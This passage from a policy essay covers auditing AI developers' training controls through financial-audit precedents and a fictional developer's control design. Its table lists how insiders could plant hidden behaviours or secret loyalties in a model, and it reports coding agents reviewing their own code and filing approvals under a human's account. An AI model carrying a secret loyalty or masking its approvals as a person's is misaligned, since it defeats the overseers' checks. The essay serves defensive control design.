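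The history of Sarbanes-Oxley gives NetChoice only partial support. Congress required the Section 404(b) audit in 2002, before the PCAOB or its standard for the audit existed. The PCAOB finished its first standard in 2004 and replaced it with a substantially revised one in 2007, after companies complained about the cost. But companies and auditors had criteria to work with from the start, because COSO had published its framework in 1992. The law that required the audit also created the PCAOB to write the missing standard.

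Illinois's SB 315 gives no agency the task of writing audit standards or criteria, and if nobody else writes them, each developer's own framework will serve as the criteria. Criteria from the AICPA, a standards institute or the regular meetings promised under the White House accord could still enter through these frameworks, because each must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer would have to explain its approach to such criteria, but the act does not plainly require it to adopt any particular set.

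NetChoice's objection is therefore a good reason to publish criteria before the first audits in 2028, and perhaps to treat the first year's reports as trials. It is a weaker argument against having audits at all, because accountants and developers have had little reason to agree on criteria for training controls while nobody had to use them.

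## Choosing an auditor and checking its work

If criteria for training controls were published, each developer could still choose its own auditor, as listed companies do. A listed company also negotiates the fee and decides whether to keep the auditor on, even though investors rely on that auditor to catch the company's mistakes and lies. An auditor may lose the client within months of giving an adverse opinion, but it faces consequences for overlooking a problem only much later, if the problem comes to light at all.

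Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and about $27 million for other services, so a partner who challenged the accounts put both sums at risk. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies still pay their own auditors, but the act added rules to limit this conflict of interest.

### The independence rules

Section 201 of the Act bans an audit firm from selling a company it audits certain other services, including bookkeeping, valuations, the design of financial computer systems and outsourced internal audit. Auditors should not assess their own work, and they can be firmer with a client that doesn't also buy consulting from them. Tax advice and some other services remain legal if the audit committee approves them beforehand. The ban doesn't address the audit fee, which at a large company is big enough by itself to make a partner reluctant to lose the client.

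Long relationships can also make partners lenient, so the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must both leave it after five consecutive years. A successor has less reason to defend old judgements, but works for the same firm, which may have stood by them for decades. KPMG, for example, audited General Electric for more than a century. In 2011 the PCAOB raised the idea of requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but dropped it after strong opposition.

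Some auditors hope for a job with the client. The Act's cooling-off rule bars a firm from auditing a company if the chief executive, chief financial officer or another senior financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm during the preceding year. This makes it harder to reward a lenient auditor with a senior post. But the rule covers few jobs and only the preceding year. Enron's chief accounting officer moved from Andersen to Enron in 1991, a decade before the collapse, so the rule would not have applied to him.

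The Act's most important protection against tampering ordered by a chief executive is that the board's audit committee, made up only of independent directors, hires, pays and oversees the auditor. A finance chief can no longer dismiss an auditor for asking awkward questions. But the money still comes from the company, and the directors learn much of what they know about the audit from management. They may also want to avoid an adverse opinion that reflects badly on them. At an AI developer, the committee could not protect an unwelcome auditor for long if the founder had enough votes to replace the board.

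### How the PCAOB inspects audits

Congress also required the PCAOB to check finished audits. Each year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and examine parts of each, often the work on revenue or inventory. They read the auditor's working papers and question the people who did the audit.

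George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, writes in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the PCAOB must publish a report on every inspection of a public-company auditor. He calls this duty unique among US regulators with inspection powers. The inspected firm sees a draft and has 30 days to contest it before the Board. It can then ask the SEC to review the final version. Kramer adds that criticism of a firm's internal quality control stays confidential if the firm corrects the problem within a year.

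Part I.A of the report contains the most serious findings, which concern audits where, according to the PCAOB, the firm "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence to support its opinion(s)" on the accounts, on ICFR or on both. For example, an auditor might select sales to test from a list produced by the client's computer without checking that the list was complete. The accounts may still be correct despite such a deficiency.

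*PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) summarises the latest figures, from an October 2026 report by PCAOB staff. Inspectors examined parts of 780 audits and visited 143 firms.

| Audit firms | Part I.A deficiency rate, 2024 | Part I.A deficiency rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four in the US (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
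| Six largest US network firms (the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton) | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms, inspected annually | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms, inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

The rate differs a good deal among the six largest firms. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had a rate of 5%, PwC 9% and KPMG 13%, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). BDO had 34% and Grant Thornton 33%.

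The overall share of unsound audits may be higher or lower than the nearly one quarter found among those inspected. As Ho and Flook point out, inspectors choose audits mostly by risk and only some at random, so the audits they see probably have more deficiencies than average. But inspectors examine only parts of each audit and must miss some deficiencies. Nobody knows how far these two biases offset each other. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, adds that results may not be comparable between firms or from year to year. This caution is convenient for firms with bad results, but it applies equally to good results.

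### Doubts about the 2025 results

Kramer finds the Big Four's improvement implausibly large. Their earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% for 2025. Kramer estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that luck alone explains the fall from 20% to 8%, but that calculation does not rule out a change in which audits the inspectors chose.

Kramer suspects that the Board, or less likely the SEC, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. The evidence is indirect. The previous year's four reports all had the same date, but the latest ones were spread over nine weeks, which could mean that some firms contested their drafts. Ernst & Young's report came last, and its rate had dropped from 28% to 5%. The PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at Ernst & Young, and Kramer wants to know whether they recused themselves from any dispute over its report. Kramer admits that all this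 is speculative, since the law keeps the process secret.

Ernst & Young attributes the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said in October that the Board was still working out what had caused it. The figures in Jha are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the largest firms received favours, because smaller American firms with much less political influence improved by even more percentage points. Either a general change in inspections or a real improvement across the profession would fit that pattern.

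### A weakened regulator

In 2025 Congress came close to abolishing the PCAOB. On 22 May the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have transferred the Board's work to the SEC. On 19 June the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision broke the Byrd Rule, which limits what this kind of budget bill may contain, and the provision was removed (TXCPA, *Saved by the Byrd Rule*, 2025).

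The PCAOB survived with new leaders and less money. Its chair was forced out in July 2025. It brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors that year, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The SEC then cut the Board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million and its chair's pay by 52%, although the SEC's chair said the mission "remains crucial", CFO Dive reports. The SEC also replaced all but one of the Board's members. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that such turnover has happened before when administrations changed.

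Logothetis now wants inspectors to draw on audit firms' internal assessments to find risky audits, and thinks this could let them inspect more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). The Board has also proposed rescinding a rule that requires the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, as Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports. Both changes would put more trust in audit firms' assessments of themselves, roughly as the profession did before 2002.

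### SOC 2 and the Delve allegations

SOC 2 auditors still work largely under that older system, called peer review. About every three years, another accounting firm examines a selection of the auditor's engagements, including at least one SOC engagement, and grades the auditor pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. The auditor chooses and pays its reviewer, subject to approval by the body that runs the programme, so the reviewer has the same kind of conflict of interest as the auditor has with its own clients. The AICPA publishes the results for only some firms, so a customer holding a SOC 2 report may have to ask the auditor for its grade.

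In March 2026, an anonymous writer on Substack accused Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for such audits, of fabricating evidence of controls and writing auditors' conclusions for them. The writer, who used the name "DeepDelver" and claimed to have worked at one of Delve's customers, also alleged that nearly all of Delve's customers used one of two audit firms, and that these firms approved the reports without a real examination.

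Delve denied the allegations. It said that it does not issue audit reports, that only independent licensed auditors reach the conclusions, and that customers may use their own auditor. It described the allegedly fabricated evidence as templates like those other compliance companies provide.

An anonymous post does not prove that any particular report was false, but Delve's reply confirms that it maintains a network of auditors and offers them to its customers. An auditor in such a network may depend on the software company for steady work, and the software company wants its customers to pass quickly. Independence rules that cover only the auditor and the audited company can miss this conflict of interest. Peer review could also miss it, or find it up to three years late. AI developers will probably buy similar software to prepare for audits of their training, so their auditors should have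 to disclose who introduced them to the client.

### Who may audit an AI developer

Illinois's SB 315 forbids a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the fee nor its size may depend on the result. These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, such as an auditor owning shares in the developer. But the act does not expressly ban consulting or require rotation or a cooling-off period. It also lets the developer choose the auditor without specifying who inside the company must make that choice.

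The act does not define "financial interest", so Andersen's relationship with Enron might have been lawful under these rules, depending on whether the term includes a large consulting contract. An accounting firm would also have to follow its profession's stricter independence rules, but an AI evaluation company might have no such rules to follow.

The White House accord specifies even less about who may do the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter entry rules. Her objection still holds, because a developer could honor the accord by hiring either a demanding auditor or the firm that had designed its controls.

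The December timetable, which came after Desai's November article, adds a difficulty because the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the target date for their independent board committees to meet. Unless a company already has a suitable committee, its managers will choose the auditor that the directors inherit.

#### The shortage of competent people

An audit of training controls needs people who can read training code and recognise a suspicious change to a dataset. It also needs people who know how to obtain a complete population, test a sample and document the results so others can check them. Accounting firms have plenty of the auditing skill, and AI laboratories and evaluation groups have most of the technical skill. Desai says neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

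SB 315 requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could perhaps meet this requirement by having hired a few consultants. Safety expertise is also not quite the right expertise for auditing training, because someone skilled at testing whether a model will help make a weapon may know little about who can alter a data pipeline.

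Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, sets a much higher standard in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* He thinks the audit team must match the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Few organisations could assemble such a team. METR, with about thirty people, would struggle to cover one large developer this way.

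Financial auditors solve part of this problem by hiring specialists, such as actuaries to check a company's pension estimates. The auditor remains responsible for the opinion and has to know enough to challenge the specialist. A similar partnership could work for AI, but the best specialists have usually worked for a developer, often recently. A long cooling-off period would exclude many of them, and without one, people could audit training runs they had helped plan. Former employees of a rival would be less compromised, although the developer would worry about protecting its secrets.

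In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to what the companies' own risk teams have. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators with a badge, a desk and invitations to Friday drinks would find it hard to criticise people who had become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also says auditors need access to people above all. An evaluator who works beside the engineers is more likely to hear of an odd request from the chief executive than one who visits twice a year. Rotating evaluators regularly, as finance already does with audit partners, would preserve some of that advantage.

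### An accredited profession and an overseer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest proposal for building such a profession. It appeared with the launch of AVERI, a non-profit institute founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief (Fortune, 2026). The paper recommends an accreditation programme with several tiers of certificate and endorsements for specialities, so that a person could qualify to audit information security, for example, without qualifying for everything else. An organisation without the necessary range of expertise could subcontract or form a consortium.

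Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and would standardise the terms on which developers hire them, to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and audit work. A scandal at KPMG shows why moves between an overseer and the firms it inspects need similar limits. Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG who had recently left the PCAOB obtained confidential lists of the audits its inspectors planned to examine, and KPMG staff reviewed some of the files again before the inspections. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019.

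The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This non-profit body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) had already argued for dedicated boards on the grounds that the existing way of developing AI standards is harmful. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that an overseer needs income that a hostile government cannot easily cut, and that it should publish its findings on each auditor and how it chose the audits it inspected. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a fall in deficiencies means that audits have improved.

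Several states have begun on smaller parts of this. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California has passed one law that creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone unregistered from offering an AI audit, and another that asks a state agency to convene interested parties to write standards for the auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised legislators on some of these measures. Customers can use a register to check who is allowed to conduct an audit, but somebody still has to inspect the audits.

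#### Other ways of paying

Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. One option is for every large developer to pay into a common fund, with an overseer assigning the auditors and paying them from it. The PCAOB already gets similar funding from a fee on public companies and broker-dealers, but it does not assign auditors to companies.

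Good evidence for this idea comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the plants cut their pollution.

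The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the payment alone achieved. Chimney smoke is also easier to measure again than a training run is to audit again, because a second audit team would need access to the same records and perhaps the same people. Random assignment would be hard while only a handful of organisations can do the work, and a developer could reasonably object to an assigned auditor that also works for a competitor. But an overseer could take over paying auditors and deciding whether to renew their contracts long before there were enough auditors to assign at random.

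### The case against requiring audits

A legal duty to buy audits guarantees income to whoever is allowed to sell them. PwC sells audits, Schellman sells AI assurance, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for organisations that evaluate models or insure AI. These interests are a reason to look closely at whom an accreditation scheme would exclude, though they don't make the arguments wrong. A ban on unregistered auditors might keep out frauds, but it might also exclude a small university team that would have found more problems than a large firm.

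Entry rules can also leave a market with very few firms. The Big Four accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market, and an overseer would hesitate to close one of the four because so many clients would need a new auditor at once. AI overseers could face this problem sooner, since there are fewer competent AI auditors to begin with. Desai also warns that an expensive audit process could shut out smaller developers. SB 315 avoids most of that problem by requiring audits only of large developers, but large customers may still demand the same audits from developers of any size.

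A more basic objection is that a company required to have an audit mainly wants a clean report at a low price, and auditors will compete to provide it. A company that commissions an audit voluntarily may hope to learn something from it. Brundage and colleagues themselves list a "checkbox exercise" among the dangers. Investors and lenders also valued audits enough that about four in five companies on the New York Stock Exchange had outside auditors in 1926, before any federal securities law. On this view, legislators should let customers, insurers and investors decide which AI audits are worth buying.

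Supporters of a mandate reply that competent auditors will not appear until somebody has to hire them. An August 2026 opinion article in Fortune makes this argument for the FRONTIER Act, predicting that a market for licensed verification organisations would attract engineers and other experts. That may be true over several years, but in the first year developers would compete for the few competent auditors, and some would end up with bad ones. A mandate should therefore leave time to train more auditors first.

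Voluntary audits are particularly weak against insider tampering. Investors in 1926 wanted audits because false accounts would cost them money. A model with a secret loyalty could harm people who never bought anything from its developer while serving its customers well, so the customers might see little reason to pay for a thorough audit. And if the chief executive planted the loyalty, a voluntary system lets that same person decide whether an audit happens. These are good reasons to require audits of training controls at the few largest developers, but they don't justify requiring them at every company that makes or uses AI.

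## Designing training controls and testing the design

An auditor can test only the controls a developer has. AI developers already have some of the controls they need, such as passwords, code review and backups, because the computers that train models require them like any others. Financial auditors have tested such controls for decades, so their methods are a sensible place to start.

### From IT controls to training controls

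Accounting software carries out many controls automatically. For example, it may block payment of an invoice unless the amount matches a purchase order. But anyone who can edit the software can disable that check without changing any invoice. Auditors therefore also test general IT controls. According to KPMG's *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025), these keep automated controls working and protect the integrity of data in a company's systems. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12* told auditors to find out which general controls a company's automated controls depend on.

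General controls usually cover program development, program changes, computer operations, and access to programs and data, according to *Process Elements*, documentation from the software vendor TIBCO. The first two amount to change management. Auditors also look for separation of duties across the whole system.

In finance, access controls limit who can post to the ledger. An AI developer needs to limit who can alter datasets, training code and weights, by any route. The Australian auditing standard *ASA 315* (AUASB, 2021) states that general controls over databases typically address unauthorised updates made by opening the database directly or running a script. AI developers have the same weakness, because a careful approval process for datasets achieves little if a storage administrator can overwrite the approved file.

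**Change management.** A company tests and approves changes to its accounting software before they take effect. In AI training, this control has to cover new data and settings as well as new code, because all three affect what the model learns.

**Operations** covers running scheduled jobs, handling failures and keeping backups. In training, the equivalents are launching runs, repairing them when they break and saving intermediate copies of the model.

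**Separation of duties.** *FISCAM* (2026), a manual for testing computer controls from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes separation of duties as dividing work so that no one person controls every critical stage of a process. For example, programmers should not be able to move their own code into the live system, system administrators should not maintain the logs of administrators' activity, and IT staff should not initiate business transactions. At an AI developer, the people who administer the cluster would therefore not decide what to train on it, and the engineer who writes a change would not approve it or launch the run that uses it.

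The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has applied many of these ideas to companies that train models. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to look for separation between data curation and model deployment, and between designing a model and operating its training. It also asks for records of who approved each training launch. The guidelines cover much besides tampering, including bias, uptime and disaster recovery, but a developer could take much of its list of training controls from them. SOC 2 allows this because its criteria set outcomes without prescribing how to achieve them, as the accounting firm Baker Tilly notes.

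### One model from data to release

Marlow is a fictional developer. In a year, it merges 10,000 changes into the shared copy of its training code, accepts 600 datasets, and launches 40 large training runs. It counts any run that changes weights intended for release as large, even a short round of fine-tuning.

To make a model, Marlow's staff first admit the training data. Engineers then change the training code, including the reward signal, which scores the model's answers in later stages of training so that it learns to give answers that score well. They launch a run and repair it when something goes wrong. The run saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Finally, someone chooses a checkpoint, and others approve its release.

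An insider could tamper at any of these steps. Marlow needs preventive controls, which stop an unauthorised change, and detective controls, which find one afterwards. Several of these controls use a fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, which is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file produces a different string.

| Step | How an insider could tamper | Preventive control | Detective control | Record |
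|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting data | Add examples that teach a hidden behaviour | Runs can read only admitted datasets; someone outside the requester's team must approve admission | A daily program compares stored files with their fingerprints at admission; reviewers read random examples | Source, fingerprint, requester, approvers and purpose |
| Changing training code or the reward signal | Reward answers that favour one person | The code repository rejects changes that lack independent approval | Another team scores a fixed set of answers before and after each reward change; staff compare all merged changes with approvals weekly | Exact change, review comments, identities and both sets of scores |
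| Launching a run | Use unapproved data, settings or starting weights | The launch service accepts only admitted data, merged code and approved settings | Staff compare the cluster's usage records with approved launches | Signed list of the data, code, settings and starting weights |
| Intervening mid-run | Swap data or edit weights during a repair | On-call engineers may only pause, restart or roll back a run alone; anything else needs a second person | Someone off the on-call rota reviews each intervention the next day; direct edits to stored weights trigger an alert | Each command, with its time, author and reason, in a log that cluster administrators cannot edit |
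| Choosing a checkpoint | Pick or substitute one that has the hidden behaviour | Marlow fixes the selection rule before the run ends, and a different team applies it | A reviewer compares the chosen file's fingerprint with the run's record and investigates departures from the rule | All checkpoints, with fingerprints and scores, and the reason for the choice |
| Approving release | Release weights other than those the evaluators tested | Customer-facing servers load only weights that the release service signed after approval | A program regularly compares the weights in use with the approved fingerprint | Signed approval that names the fingerprint, test results and unresolved problems |

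Preventive controls matter more here than in much of accounting, where a company can usually reverse a false entry found before it publishes its accounts. Marlow can discard a corrupted model if it finds the tampering before release. But if the model has already written training data for its successors, Marlow has to find and check those successors too. The detective controls therefore need deadlines tied to release and to any internal use of the model.

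The reward signal needs a broad definition because it may come from another model that grades answers according to written instructions. Changing one sentence of those instructions can change what the model being trained learns. If Marlow keeps the instructions in a settings file outside its code repository, the approval rule for code will not apply to them. The inventory of controlled items should therefore start with everything that can affect the weights, wherever staff store it.

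Mid-run interventions resemble the entries WorldCom's finance staff made after the quarter closed. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider controls over late or unusual journal entries when they assess the risks of fraud and management override. Marlow's engineers have good reasons to intervene in a run, such as skipping a batch of data that has made training unstable. But the same command could remove the examples that teach the model to refuse an illegal order. A colleague is unlikely to ask many questions at three in the morning with thousands of chips idle. Under the table, the on-call engineer can therefore take only a few simple actions alone, and everything goes to review the next day.

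Checkpoint selection is easy to overlook because an insider can exploit it without altering anything. Checkpoints from the same run can behave differently, and an insider who knows which one best retained a hidden behaviour only has to argue that it is the best model. If Marlow fixes a selection rule beforehand, that argument is harder to make, though the team will sometimes have a legitimate reason to depart from the rule.

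For the last step, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests a cryptographic check that the deployed model is the one that underwent safety evaluation. Developers often compress a model before serving it to customers, which changes the weights and therefore the cryptographic fingerprint. Marlow would have to record the compression as a separate step and test the compressed version. Otherwise, the check would fail every time and staff would learn to ignore it.

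### Walking one dataset through

An auditor could test the design of Marlow's data controls by following one of the 600 datasets. Suppose it contains 8,000 sample conversations that teach the model to answer legal questions. A contractor wrote some of them, and an older Marlow model wrote the rest.

The auditor reads the admission policy and the request, and asks the engineer who filed the request where the conversations came from. The request should name the contractor and the exact version of the older model. The auditor then watches a reviewer handle a similar request to see what appears on the reviewer's screen. The auditor also checks that the approval covers the file's fingerprint, because if it covers only the file name, someone can replace the file afterwards and keep the approval.

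The auditor follows the dataset into a training run and checks that the launch record contains the same fingerprint. Finally, the auditor asks Marlow to try launching a run with an altered version of the file in a test copy of the system. The launch service should refuse. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends a similar test, in which the auditor confirms that unauthorised staff cannot start retraining a model.

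A second trace should start with a file that a training run read and work back to the file's approval. As with the list of user accounts, this can reveal cases that bypassed approval.

The PCAOB also advises auditors to ask questions that go beyond the single transaction. At Marlow, an auditor might ask who approves datasets when the usual reviewer is away, or whether a senior colleague has ever asked for a rushed approval. The PCAOB says that a walkthrough combining such questions with observation and inspection of documents is usually enough to evaluate a control's design.

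#### Two approvals from one team

Suppose Marlow's policy requires two approvals from people other than the requester. The software enforces the rule, and two people approved the legal dataset before it was admitted. But the auditor checks the organisation chart and finds that both approvers report to the requester.

This control fails on design. It is meant to prevent one person from getting data into training alone, but the team leader sets both approvers' workloads and influences their pay. She may be able to get both approvals just by telling them that the dataset is urgent. If all 600 of the year's datasets were approved this way, a test of operating effectiveness would find no deviations, even though the control was not serving its purpose. GAO recognises this problem, since it tells organisations in its manual to identify duties that no single organisational unit should combine, as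 well as those that no single individual should.

Marlow might reasonably reply that only the leader's own team understands legal data, and that an outsider would approve whatever the experts recommended. A better design would keep one approver from the team, for expertise, and add one from outside the leader's reporting line. The admission software should pick the outsider so that the leader cannot choose a friend. The outsider also needs enough time to examine the data and the authority to refuse it.

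A small developer may not have enough people to separate duties. GAO accepts alternatives in that case, such as a supervisor's review or later monitoring of the logs. A supervisor's review doesn't help when the supervisor made the request, so a small developer would have to rely on monitoring by someone else. The monitoring must also be precise enough to catch the problem. An independent reading of the admitted datasets might reveal a bad one, while a monthly count would not. Every reporting line eventually leads to the chief executive, and no choice of approvers inside the company fully solves that problem.

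The walkthrough may also reveal that the reviewer's screen shows only a summary and 20 random conversations. A few dozen planted conversations could then easily escape notice, and each might look harmless even to someone who read it. Approval would therefore show that Marlow authorised the data, but it would be weak evidence that the data is safe. Marlow could require closer reading of the smaller datasets it uses in the final stages of training.

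Once Marlow corrects the design, the auditor must check that the new rule is in force. GAO treats implementation as a separate test, after design and before operating effectiveness. A policy that takes effect next quarter provides no protection until then, even if it is well designed.

### What a signature proves

The walkthrough relied on Marlow's records, and an insider who can alter training may be able to alter records too. Digital signatures make this harder. The signer uses a secret key to produce a signature for a particular file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone later edits the file, the check fails.

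A customer who downloads a program cannot easily tell whether it was built from the published code, so software companies have developed schemes for keeping signed records. Three of these schemes would be useful for AI training.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for recording provenance, meaning where software came from and how it was built. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, now maintains it. The first build level only requires the producer to supply a provenance record. At the second, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At the third, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the people whose code it builds. Marlow could apply the same idea by having its launch service, rather than the researcher, sign a record that links each checkpoint to its data, code, settings and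 starting weights.

In the in-toto framework, the project's owner signs a plan that lists the sequence of steps, who may perform each one and how the output of one feeds into the next. Whoever performs a step signs the fingerprints of its inputs and outputs. A program can then verify that an authorised key signed each step and that the fingerprints match from one step to the next. If someone replaced the legal dataset between admission and launch, the fingerprints would not match.

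Model signing is simpler. The developer signs the fingerprints of all the files in a finished model so that users can detect any later change. The signature does not by itself show how the developer trained the model. Auditors who follow the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines would verify that a developer signs its weights and checkpoints and checks them before deployment.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the key signed this exact file, not that the signer read it, understood it, signed freely or had the authority to approve it. Authority depends on Marlow's list of permitted keys, and anyone who can add a key to that list can create an approver. The auditor should therefore test control over the list as carefully as control over the data.

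Signatures also don't show whether data is good. A poisoned dataset that went through the proper approvals will pass every cryptographic check, from admission to release. If someone discovers the poison later, Marlow can use the provenance record to identify every model that trained on it. Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors trace a worrying output back through the data pipeline to its source.

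Signature checks also cannot detect runs that an administrator starts outside the launch service, because those runs have no signature to check. Marlow has to compare its signed launches with an independent measure of activity, such as the cluster's usage records, to find them.

The people who operate the signing service can also sign a false record. SLSA's third level protects the key from the service's users, but Marlow employs both the users and the operators. Marlow could give control of the service to a group with no role in training, or have an outside body hold a copy of each record as soon as the service creates it. For some software, an outsider can rebuild the program from its code and check that the result is identical to the released version. Repeating a large training run is far more expensive than rebuilding a program and may not produce exactly the same weights.

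### Daily experiments and wide access

Accounting systems change slowly compared with AI research. Marlow's 10,000 training-code changes amount to about 40 per working day, and its researchers also run many small experiments that never lead to a release. If each experiment needed an outside approver, research would slow badly, and the approvers would probably stop reading what they approved.

A more practical design lets researchers work freely inside an experimental area and applies the controls at its boundary. The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines support this approach by separating research from production engineering, with formal stages of promotion between them. A Marlow researcher could try any data or code in an experiment. To use the result in a model for release, the researcher would have to submit the code as a change and the data for admission, so that others could examine both.

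Weights are harder to bring across the boundary than code, which a reviewer can read. Nobody can read a hidden behaviour directly from billions of numbers. If Marlow starts a release run from weights produced by an uncontrolled experiment, the controls on the later run will not cover what the model has already learned. The safest rule is to ban such weights and repeat the experiment with admitted data and reviewed code. That will sometimes be expensive, and researchers will ask for exceptions. Marlow should record these exceptions, and the auditor should examine them first.

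Marlow could also review changes according to risk, since editing the reward signal needs more scrutiny than correcting a spelling mistake in a comment. But an insider would then try to make a dangerous change look routine. The risk level should therefore depend on which parts of training the change can affect, and whoever wrote the change should not be able to lower it by how they describe it.

Marlow can more easily combine wide access with control if it separates read access from write access. Researchers often need to inspect data and weights to find out why a model behaves strangely. Reading them creates a risk of theft but does not alter the model. Marlow could let many people read, let few write, and grant emergency write access that expires after a few hours.

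Some tools, such as notebooks, blur this distinction. Researchers often use these interactive documents to run code a piece at a time, and a notebook may leave no reliable history of what someone ran. The Cloud Security Alliance lists notebooks among the things a developer's policies should secure. At Marlow, notebooks could read from the store of admitted data but not write to it.

### AI agents as insiders

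Separation of duties relies on a second person reviewing the first person's work. Increasingly, AI agents both write and review code. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents started more than 40% of pull requests (proposed code changes) on the code-hosting platform GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Anthropic's deputy security chief, Clinton, says in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude models write about 80% of the company's merged code.

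*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote, but only 14% said they had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in showing a problem, but it is plainly common for agents to review their own code.

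Suppose a Marlow engineer tells one agent to write a change and another to approve it. The record shows two identities, but one person directed both. For separation of duties, an agent should count as the same party as whoever instructs it, so its approval should not satisfy a rule that requires an independent approver.

#### Approvals under a human's name

The record may not even show that an agent was involved. Adam Manji, technical lead at the financial start-up Bashi AI, audited his own GitHub account's approvals. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026) reports that, of 263 merges that required a second person, 71 rested only on an approval that an AI agent had filed under Manji's account. GitHub recorded each of those approvals as his, and he had kept no record of which approvals he had decided himself and which he had delegated.

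An auditor who checked those 71 merges in the usual way would have found an authorised person's approval on each one. Marlow needs to give every agent its own identity and stop agents from using a human's login, because better reviewing would not solve this problem. It could also require a human to touch a physical security key to approve a high-risk change.

#### Reviewers that share a model

Separate identities do not make two agents independent if they run on the same model. If that model has a secret loyalty, the agent that writes the training code and the agent that reviews the code may both act on that loyalty. Clinton argues that Anthropic's narrowly focused review agents do not share biases and blind spots. Different instructions and information probably help agents catch different mistakes, but they cannot be expected to remove something that training put into the agents' shared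 weights.

A little evidence suggests that review by a different model helps catch ordinary bugs. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the blogger paddo (2026) used a second model to review 51 changes that Claude had already passed, and it found a serious bug in 29 of them. These are one programmer's logs, and another review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. A model from another company would be more independent than a second copy of Marlow's own model, but using it could mean showing training code to a competitor. An older model, or one that Marlow trained separately, would be a compromise.

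#### Why adding a human is not enough

Requiring a human to approve everything may not work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, 1,053 paid testers caught a dangerous command disguised as a routine request 13.6% of the time, while an automated check caught it 89% of the time. After 50 or more earlier requests, the testers caught it only about 5% of the time. They were approving an agent's commands as they worked, which is a different task from reviewing a training change, but Marlow's reviewers would face the same temptation to click through a long queue.

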